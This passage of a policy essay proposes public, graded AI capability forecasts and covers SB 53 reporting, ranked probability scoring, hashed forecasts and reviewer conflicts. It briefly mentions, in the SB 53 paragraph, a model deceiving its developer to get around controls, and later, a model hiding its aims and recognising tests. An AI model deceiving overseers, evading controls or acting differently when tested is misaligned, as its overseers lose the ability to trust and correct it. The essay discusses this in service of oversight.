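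California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires less forecasting and more disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they identify dangerous capabilities and review the framework every year. They must publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law does not require them to predict when a model will reach a threshold.

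California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve actual harm, such as a death after a loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Near misses can therefore fall outside the law, though they may be the best evidence for improving a forecast.

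SB 53's future also depends on Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. New York and Illinois have their own rules. METR staff compare these with the Californian and European rules in a guide listed in *Notes*.

### A forecast evaluation report for AI

No AI developer or institute appears to publish a regular report like the Bank of England's, which combines forecasts, outcomes, code and an analysis of errors, though several organisations publish some of these.

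| Part | What it would contain | Who publishes something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions | The exact question and test set-up, a probability for each outcome, and every later revision | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Futures Project |
| Outcomes | The result under the original wording, and who judged it | Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI, AI Futures Project |
| Error decomposition | How much came from wrong inputs, a wrong relation or wrong measurement | Apparently nobody |
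| Data and code | Scores, failed runs, inputs and the grading program | METR and Epoch AI, for some of their benchmark work |

Developers contribute mostly data. Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released pretraining losses. Neither company appears to publish dated capability forecasts and then grade them. Outsiders can't easily do the error decomposition without the developers' records of compute and test set-ups.

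In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published an eight-parameter model that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The model is small enough to rerun easily later with the true inputs. An expert's unexplained guess of 2032 might be just as accurate, but if it were wrong, it would be much harder to learn from the error.

**Scoring dates.** The most useful forecasts would predict when a model will pass an alert or danger threshold. The Brier score is a poor fit, because it treats a forecast that is one quarter late the same as one that is years late. The ranked probability score fixes this by comparing cumulative probabilities:

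$$\text{RPS} = \sum_k (F_k - O_k)^2$$

Here *F*ₖ is the forecast probability that the model passes the threshold by the end of quarter *k*, and *O*ₖ is 1 if it has and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model passes the threshold in the second quarter, and two forecasters had each given that quarter a 10% chance. The first put the remaining 90% on the third quarter, and the second put it on some date after the fourth. Both have a Brier score of 1.62, but over the four quarters the first has a ranked probability score of 0.81 and the second has 2.43. The second forecast deserves the worse score because safeguards scheduled around it would have been ready much later.

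Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but a forecast about the old threshold should still be graded against it. Otherwise a developer could improve its record by changing the threshold. When a definition changes, the report should show results under both the old and new definitions, and the developer should keep running the old test for at least one more model.

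The report should include both surprises and thresholds that forecasters wrongly expected models to reach. It should also list withdrawn questions and missing test results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A grading program that anyone can run would help make tests repeatable.

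Such a report would not settle whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Outsiders can test some claims, such as dated capability forecasts. Claims that a model has no hidden aims are much harder to make testable, especially if the model can recognise a test.

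### Secrecy, commercial interest and cost

Anthropic gives a serious reason for its redactions. Details of training methods could help rivals build dangerous models sooner, and details of a successful biological test could help an attacker. Sharing secrets with evaluators also carries some risk. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

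Most of a forecast evaluation can avoid these details. A developer could report, without publishing the task, that a model passed a biological threshold two quarters earlier than expected. It could release sensitive forecasts after a year, as the Fed releases its Tealbooks after about five years. To prove that nobody had edited a forecast in the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash on the day it made the forecast. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The file should include a long random string so that nobody can work out the contents by trying likely answers. A neutral registry should accept only one forecast per question, because otherwise a developer could submit several and reveal only the best.

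Some information would stay secret, and the outside reviewer should state which conclusions depend on it. METR's table of missing evidence is a good model for doing this. Companies may be overestimating how much they need to hide, since Anthropic published its loss curve and scores for unreleased models only a month after METR's heavily redacted assessment.

Commercial interest could distort a developer's forecasts. A developer may want to predict fast progress when talking to investors and slow progress when talking to regulators. It could also choose questions that are easy to forecast. The best protection is for outsiders to write the questions, put the same ones to independent forecasters and publish all the answers together. A developer that is consistently less accurate than forecasters who lack its internal data would need to explain why.

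The reviewers also have conflicts of interest. METR accepts free access and tokens from the companies it studies, and SE Gyges quotes it acknowledging that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR's critical findings are evidence that it can resist pressure, but they don't remove the conflict. Having a public body choose and rotate the reviewers would help, if there are enough qualified people.

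Cost is the weakest of these objections for a leading developer. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks of staff time, which comes to a little over $300,000 at an assumed $600,000 per person-year, including overheads. METR (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and it later secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Grading forecasts should take less work than a full risk assessment because much of the data already exists.

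Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding, and grading old forecasts takes time they could spend testing new models. A first report could therefore cover perhaps 20 questions on the capabilities closest to a danger threshold, and grade the forecasts using results from tests that developers already run. Small developers far from the frontier could skip the report.
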